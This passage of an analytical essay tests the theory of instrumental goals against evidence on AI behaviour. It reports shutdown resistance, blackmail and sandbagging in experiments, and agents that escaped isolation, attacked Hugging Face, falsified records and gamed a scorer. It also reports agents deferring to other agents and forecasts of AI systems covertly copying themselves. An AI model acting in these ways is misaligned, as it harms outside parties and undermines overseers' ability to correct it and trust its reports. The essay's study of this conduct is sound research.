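The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also considers agents with randomly chosen desires, but reaches a weaker conclusion. According to Clark, Gallow finds that such agents are somewhat biased towards keeping their present desires and towards choices that leave more options open later. He finds no bias towards survival, and would give at most even odds that the agent acts to promote it.

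Gallow also argues that the results depend on how one spreads probability over possible desires. In the example above, how often the system resists depends on how finely we describe what it could do, even though the system is the same. If we gave random scores to two outcomes, "on" and "off", it would resist half the time. Dividing "on" into three outcomes raises this to 75 per cent, and dividing it into 99 raises it to 99 per cent.

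Thorstad imagines operators exploiting this by letting a system enter a "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep, instead of switching it off. The system can move between these states but never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland has a hundred states and there are three outcomes elsewhere, about 97 per cent of systems with random goals will go in. So if counting outcomes is a good guide to real systems, the danger has an easy solution. But counting outcomes is a poor guide if a clever system would treat all hundred states as much the same as being off.

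Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much from rearranged goals about the systems people will build. He would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on the two would make him a robber, but luck alone doesn't explain why he isn't one. A defender of the theorem could answer that training is less reliable than a good upbringing, and cite the network that went to the corner of the maze after researchers moved the cheese. Thorstad responds that such examples rely on very simple systems, whereas language models have learned general ideas, such as theft, that they can apply in new situations.

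Clark's reply to Gallow does not rely on random goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown makes success less likely, however we count the outcomes. This seems right, but it gives only the direction of the incentive and not its size, and other goals may outweigh it. Clark accepts that without a size, this is "an incentive, not a prediction". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may have limited value for prediction.

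A system that is unsure what it ought to do may have reason to allow shutdown rather than resist it. Suppose it estimates that its plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If a person who knows which is true can stop a bad plan, making it worth 0, the average rises to 8, so the system should leave the off switch alone. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published a model of this idea, the Off-Switch Game, in 2017. Clark therefore limits the argument to systems that treat their goal as settled and see no value in correction.

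Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that a system may prefer to stay on but still prefer to stop when asked. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when told.

A system might also resist shutdown for reasons that have little to do with its goal. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, distinguishes tendencies that follow from the goal people gave a system from those that arise from a chance combination of its training, its users' requests and its surroundings. Seeing a system resist shutdown does not show which kind of tendency is responsible.

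### A maths test with a shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models maths problems that they had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not tell it to comply. When the instructions included "allow yourself to be shut down", o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs. Claude and Gemini models almost always let the shutdown go ahead.

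Palisade later tested 13 models with several prompt wordings. According to Thorstad, when the prompt did not tell the models to allow shutdown, the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted it in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When Palisade made clear that Grok 4 should accept shutdown even if this interrupted its work, the rate was still 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when Palisade added that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

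*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* instead gives a figure of about 90 per cent for Grok 4 under a strengthened instruction. Palisade varied both the wording and the placement of the instruction, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the test. Either way, Grok 4 was unusual, because most models did not resist a clear instruction.

### Changing the instructions

The original result had at least two plausible explanations. The models might have been trying to stay in operation for its own sake, or trying to finish the maths problems, as the user had asked, without knowing whether this mattered more than accepting the shutdown. Both explanations predict resistance when a shutdown interrupts the task, so repeating the test under the same conditions could not have shown which was right.

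Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore changed the conditions. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes their experiments, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to collect maths problems until none were left, then submit all its answers. When it collected the third problem, it received a message that its next request would shut it down. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it immediately made that request.

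| Version of the test | Prediction if the model wants to survive | Prediction if it wants to finish the task | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task | Resists | Resists | 7% |
| Advance warning that it must accept a shutdown | Resists | Unclear | 84% |
| Told that shutdown overrides all other instructions | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it | Resists | Complies | 100% |
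| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after it submits its answers | Resists | Complies | 100% |

The first version produced the most resistance but is the least informative, because both explanations predicted resistance. They predict different behaviour in the last three versions, and in all three the model did what a system trying to finish its task would do. When the researchers tried the clarified instructions on o3 and o4-mini, neither model resisted in 500 runs, even when it expected to be wiped and replaced. Both models also complied every time the shutdown came after the task.

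Gemini complied with the shutdown in 7 per cent of runs. The researchers counted any delay as a failure to comply, so the other 93 per cent include many runs in which the model didn't sabotage the shutdown but only tried to submit its answers early or save its work. Palisade counted only successful interference, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

The model's written reasoning suggests that it may also have failed to comply because it treated the shutdown message as part of the challenge. The reasoning raised this possibility in a third of the failures with the original version, and in 89 per cent of the failures when the model had received an advance warning. One of the researchers, commenting on the post, compared the test to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. A player might reasonably assume that the real puzzle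 is how to get the key without ending the game.

Besides stating which instruction mattered more, the clarified instructions directed the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped responding altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this added direction. When the researchers tried Palisade's clearer wordings in their own version of the test, those wordings worked less well than the researchers' own.

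The results also do not rule out a weak preference for survival. A model might have one and still put clear instructions first, as Google DeepMind acknowledges. Even an absence of resistance in 1,000 runs is statistically compatible with resistance in up to about 0.3 per cent of cases. The test would also miss a preference for survival if the model recognised that the shutdown was not real.

### Survival or unfinished work

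A reader commenting on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued that Google DeepMind's explanation was a case of instrumental convergence, not an alternative to it, because the model's goal was to finish the problems and shutdown would have prevented this. On this view, the clearer wording worked only because current models give more weight to explicit instructions than to the advantages of staying on.

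One of the researchers replied that a model might resist shutdown either to finish a particular task or because training had given it a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought the experiments gave evidence only of the first, which worried him less because developers could tell a model that certain rules always override its task. The reader did not think the distinction mattered much, since a model could work out in every new session that staying on would help. He also doubted that developers could list every harmful shortcut in a prompt.

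Both sides could accept all the figures in the table. They disagree about whether future systems will get their goals mainly from instructions, which people can change, or from training, which is harder to undo.

A forecaster would have predicted the results of the last three versions correctly by assuming that the models wanted to finish the assigned task but would obey whichever instruction clearly came first. Assuming that the models had a strong general desire to survive would have led to wrong predictions.

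Omohundro's own forecast is harder to judge, because he expected resistance only if nobody explicitly counteracted it. If every case of compliance counts as successful counteraction, no result could contradict him. To make the forecast testable, he would have to specify how much counteraction a system needs, which differs between systems, since one clear sentence was enough for GPT-5 but not for Grok 4.

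Unfinished work doesn't explain every result. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment by Anthropic in which Claude 4 read fictional emails about a supervisor's plan to shut it down and tried to blackmail him. Another reader of the Google DeepMind post noted that most of the models Anthropic tested still tried blackmail when they had no explicit assigned goal and the scenario said their replacement had the same goals as they did. Anthropic suspected the causes were a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

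That scenario may have encouraged the behaviour by giving the models something to use against the supervisor. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh warn in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) that a test which supplies both a harmful action and a reason for it can't show whether a model would have thought of either by itself.

Kroiz and Singh also changed the instructions in a different kind of test. DeepSeek R1 was told that if it scored above 50 per cent in arithmetic, its developers would not release it and would make it unlearn what it knew. It scored 50 per cent or less in about 60 per cent of runs, although it was capable of nearly full marks. It might have done so because it thought the testers wanted a low score, rather than to preserve itself, since the instructions also said that they wanted to find out whether they could release it. Two changes meant to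 remove this confusion cut the rate to 6.5 and 4.2 per cent. For o3, the rate fell from about 32 per cent to zero.

Kroiz and Singh conclude that confusion fully explained the low scores. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they also made the document longer and marked the passage about consequences as one that models should ignore or would not see. A model that wanted to survive might therefore have overlooked the threat or taken it less seriously. A better test would make the testers' wishes clear without changing how prominent the threat is.

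### Tests on newer models

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, seven office-like tasks and changed one condition at a time. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually prohibited. Two tasks involved the shutdown of a machine or job the agent was working on, and others involved resources, such as another team's budget. The models made 1,680 attempts in total.

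The agents took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. A forecaster would therefore have needed to know which model was running as well as its goal.

The conditions mattered in much the way that a goal-based forecast would suggest:

- When the official procedure could not complete the task, use of the prohibited shortcut rose from 1.9 to 17.6 per cent.
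- When the policy allowed the shortcut, agents used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task than if it did.
- Telling agents that success was critical made no difference.

But even when only the shortcut would work, the agents avoided it more than 80% of the time. In one such case, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 covered a shortfall with another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The task therefore predicted when shortcuts would become more common, but assuming that the agents followed company policy predicted most individual choices better. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

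In later experiments by Potter and colleagues, cited in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), models acted to preserve another model, which a motive to preserve themselves would not obviously explain. The paper also cautions that a model's choice to keep running in a test does not show that it is motivated by self-preservation.

Training can also produce such behaviour directly. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on short answers that treated their continued operation as worth preserving. One answer, to the question "Are you alive?", was that the model was not biologically alive, followed by reasons it should keep running. The researchers then tested the models in 36 longer conversations. In one, a model acting as a university help-desk assistant argued clearly that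 it should be kept running while the university was moving its accounts, but it did not refuse instructions or deceive anyone.

A model like this would test the two explanations better than the maths problems did. Researchers could leave it with no unfinished task and tell it clearly that shutdown overrides everything else. If it still resisted, neither an interrupted task nor an unclear instruction could explain why.

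## What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer security tasks, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' records to work out why, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026).

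OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 later joined the attack. To predict this from a goal, a forecaster would have had to decide what the goal was and whether it belonged to each agent separately, to the group, or to the model that most of the agents were copies of.

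### How the investigators inferred motives

OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, which showed what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. The investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list each agent's apparent reasons. The model listed several reasons for most agents.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
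|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer (the program that marks the test) or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain access or resources that agents could share | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them, or they were dividing up the work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60 of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or earlier attempts. METR says these two aims were often hard to tell apart, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

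GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of this analysis, had also taken part in the attack, supplying about 5 per cent of the agents. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it described a malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. But they had only six days at OpenAI, and most of the transcripts were extremely long.

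The other 95 per cent or so of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI withdrew after the incident, even from its own researchers. The investigators therefore couldn't repeat the test with different instructions, as Google DeepMind did to find out why Gemini resisted shutdown.

Almost all the evidence comes from 7 to 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI set this limit and covered a longer period in its own report. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR did not investigate those events, or how training had produced the behaviour.

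A model may also write down one reason and act on another. But these agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether those actions were ethical, so they don't seem to have been writing to make themselves look good.

### Passing the test

The goal "get a good score" predicts what happened in broad terms. Each task required the agent to use one particular weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, so agents given those tasks could pass only by cheating. Agents in the office tasks set by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also took prohibited shortcuts much more often when the official procedure could not work.

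But a forecaster who knew how OpenAI marked the test and assumed the agents were maximising their score would have got the rest of their behaviour wrong. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents found a general way to work out the hidden data for any task. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the data, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. A score-maximiser with accurate beliefs would have done so, and would have had no reason to attack anyone two days later.

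The agents did not do so, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the data in the wrong way. They got this idea from a research paper about the test, and their instructions also said that other approaches would fail. They therefore spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As with the pizza drone whose map was wrong, predicting their behaviour requires knowing both their goal and their false belief.

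A forecaster who had read the same paper and instructions might have anticipated this belief. The agents could not easily correct it because each one stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed.

The agents could work out the answers before the attack began, which counts against early accounts' simpler explanation that they wanted to steal test solutions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported this explanation, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) still gave much the same one in December. It is partly right, however, because 89 of the 100 agents were looking for solutions or earlier attempts.

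Even accounting for the false belief, it is hard to predict that the agents would attack Hugging Face. They often had no clear idea how doing so would help. One of the leading attackers reasoned only that the company might have records of earlier attempts containing something new, and that the agent itself had plenty of budget left.

An attack this unlikely to succeed can still make sense for an agent that cares only about its score. Suppose honest work has no chance of success and the attack has one chance in a thousand. The agent loses nothing by trying, so it attacks. If it gave even a little weight to the harm it would do to the company, it would probably not attack. The goal of getting a good score therefore predicts the attack only if we also assume the agent cares about almost nothing else.

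One agent that organised much of the cheating behaved roughly as this would suggest. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had reason to continue. But METR notes that this agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

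### Whose score?

The agents helped one another so much that the simplest assumption, that each wanted to maximise its own score, fits their behaviour badly. They shared discoveries, seldom asked for anything in return, and didn't seem to leave the common work to others. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to learn something useful to the group. Several of these agents ended their own runs early as a result.

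One reply is that many of the volunteers had nothing to lose. Agents that had seen the hidden data in the wrong way called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did. Other agents sought out volunteers that were poisoned or had little budget left, and told one of them that it would lose nothing by sacrificing itself and would "save hundreds". Another volunteer had a very large budget left but concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

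Suppose an experiment would end an agent's run but raise each of 300 other agents' chance of passing by one percentage point. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of passing would give up 0.2 expected passes, and the others would gain 3. It should refuse if it cares only about its own score and accept if it cares about the group's total. An agent with no chance of passing loses nothing by accepting, so its acceptance is much weaker evidence that it cares about the others.

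At least one agent that expected to pass did refuse, and it reasoned as an agent maximising its own score would. It had designed an experiment to learn about the scorer but deleted it minutes before submitting its answer. It estimated that the experiment would help it in less than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20 per cent.

But another agent that still hoped to pass set up a similar experiment. It noted that the results would come too late to help its own run, and went ahead for the benefit of the "shared pool". METR says that such experiments carried a meaningful risk of spoiling the agent's own result. Having no chance of passing also doesn't fully explain why the volunteers helped, since an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to help once it couldn't pass.

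The agents may have put a lot of weight on their own scores and a little on other agents' scores. That would fit both the refusals and the sacrifices, but a forecaster who chose the weights after seeing what the agents did could explain any mixture of the two. A better test would compare how often agents accepted the same risk when they thought they had a 5, 20 or 50 per cent chance of passing.

The agents may also have been obeying other agents. One volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective." An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. If so, an agent would make sacrifices when a coordinator asked, whether or not the group benefited.

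Treating the whole group as one maximiser predicts its behaviour less well than the agents' sacrifices might suggest. Agents duplicated one another's work and sometimes ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. The group was closer to the firm as Cyert and March describe it, a coalition that relies on standing rules.

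Levine writes that the agents adopted the goal of attacking Hugging Face from another AI agent and not from any human. They did get the idea from one another, and no person had suggested that target, but most wanted to carry out the attack because OpenAI had given them a test to pass. Of the 100 agents in METR's sample, 97 had a reason connected with the scorer, while only 25 seemed to join because of an assignment or a division of labour.

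### Following the others

A rival explanation, which doesn't assume that the agents were pursuing a score, is that agents do what they see other agents doing. One attacker came close to giving this as its reason. It recognised that the attack was outside its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a record of a teammate's work containing an accepted cheat, 94 per cent then cheated themselves. When these agents were later given a new problem and an empty record, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had first seen an empty record.

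An agent whose only goal was to pass should copy a cheat that worked and avoid one that failed. To test whether agents did this or simply copied, Vaid changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, but most also copied it when it was labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. The agents therefore took some account of what would pass, but the rule "copy your teammates" predicted many of their choices better.

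Copying would also explain how fast the attack spread. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. These agents had spent hours in a group devoted largely to cheating, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how an agent would act if it came across the attack on its own.

However, copying can't explain how the cheating started. In Vaid's experiments, when agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of them cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. A forecaster would probably do best to use the score to predict whether any agent will cheat, and copying to predict how far the cheating will spread.

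### Deceiving people and declining to take part

At least a fifth of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of what they had done, and about 7 per cent managed it in small tests. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer rather than to hide from OpenAI's staff. They showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which a person investigating them would probably read.

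METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. In one of the clearest cases, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's files. But the agents often thought about how to get past automatic security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step. A forecaster who assumed the agents wanted to hide their actions from people would have expected much more secrecy.

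The agents didn't try to inform people either. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did alert one. One reasoned that reporting a problem wasn't its task.

The agents' motive matters less to people who rely on the records, because a falsified record misleads them whether or not the agent meant it to. The motive matters more for predicting what the agents would do next. Agents trying to fool a scorer might stop once they learned that it didn't read their transcripts, but agents trying to hide from people would not.

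One agent refused to take part, reasoning that the activity was malicious and should be avoided. Others were oddly inconsistent about what they objected to. One agent asked the group for permission to email a real person and request access to some data. Another agent, which had made one of the discoveries on which the attack depended, objected that this would be manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea.

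METR concludes that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One could therefore reasonably predict that an agent on the message board would join, but the exceptions show that the score was not the only influence on the agents' behaviour.

### What the old forecasts got right

The incident seems to confirm Omohundro's warning about the chess robot, made almost twenty years ago. The OpenAI agents had a similarly narrow task, and they broke into an outside company's computers because they thought it might help. In two-thirds of METR's sample, the agents also sought access or resources for general use, as the theory of instrumental goals suggests.

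But the forecast gave only the general direction of the agents' behaviour, and even experts who knew that the attack had happened guessed wrongly about its details. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, lists five things she had misunderstood before she saw the evidence. She had expected a few agents acting separately, not 1,200 in contact with one another, and had thought they wanted the answers. She was also surprised by how much they communicated, the sacrifices they made and their efforts to falsify records.

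The old forecasts succeeded for some purposes but not others. Knowing that agents with impossible tasks might try to break out was reason enough to isolate them better, whatever they hoped to find. But an investigator could not have used that knowledge to decide which records to check, and Hugging Face could not have used it to see that it was a likely target.

Cotra has since forecast that AI agents will probably be able, within six months, to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company, and that another jump in ambition and cooperation could make them try. The July agents provide only limited support for the claim about motive, because their plans centred on passing a test and, as Cotra says, they were not trying very hard to be sneaky. She argues that they could easily have done more to hide if they had been concerned about people rather than the scorer.

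### Cheating in other models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* suggests that not all AI agents seek high scores as single-mindedly as these did, so a forecaster may not be able to assume the same goal for every agent. The tracker, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The figures below come from the tracker and from two reports on it, one by InternetUA and the other by Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

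| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in less than 1 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 63 per cent, so a prediction that an agent won't cheat would almost always be right for the first model but usually wrong for the second. Knowing the developer helps only a little, because the cheating rates of Google's models differ by a factor of almost eight.

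These rates measure how agents behaved but don't show why. Faisal explains that Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent may have been pursuing a high score, but it could equally have been trying to finish quickly or have failed to consider whether the file was in use.

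A low rate of cheating doesn't show that a model is indifferent to its score either. When honest work is enough to pass, a model that aims for a high score has no need to cheat, so it will behave like one that aims to do the job properly. Their behaviour differs most when honest work can't succeed, as with many of the tasks in OpenAI's July test.

The choice of test matters. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute gave cybersecurity tasks to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests. All five tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so about 14 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was much lower, but GPT-5.4 is an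 older model and was given different tasks, so the comparison can't show whether OpenAI's newer models pursue high scores less strongly.

Even a very low rate of cheating may not reliably predict what a large group will do. If 10,000 agents each had a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, about 80 would cheat. If the others could see those 80, many might copy them, because in Vaid's experiments most of the agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate do it.
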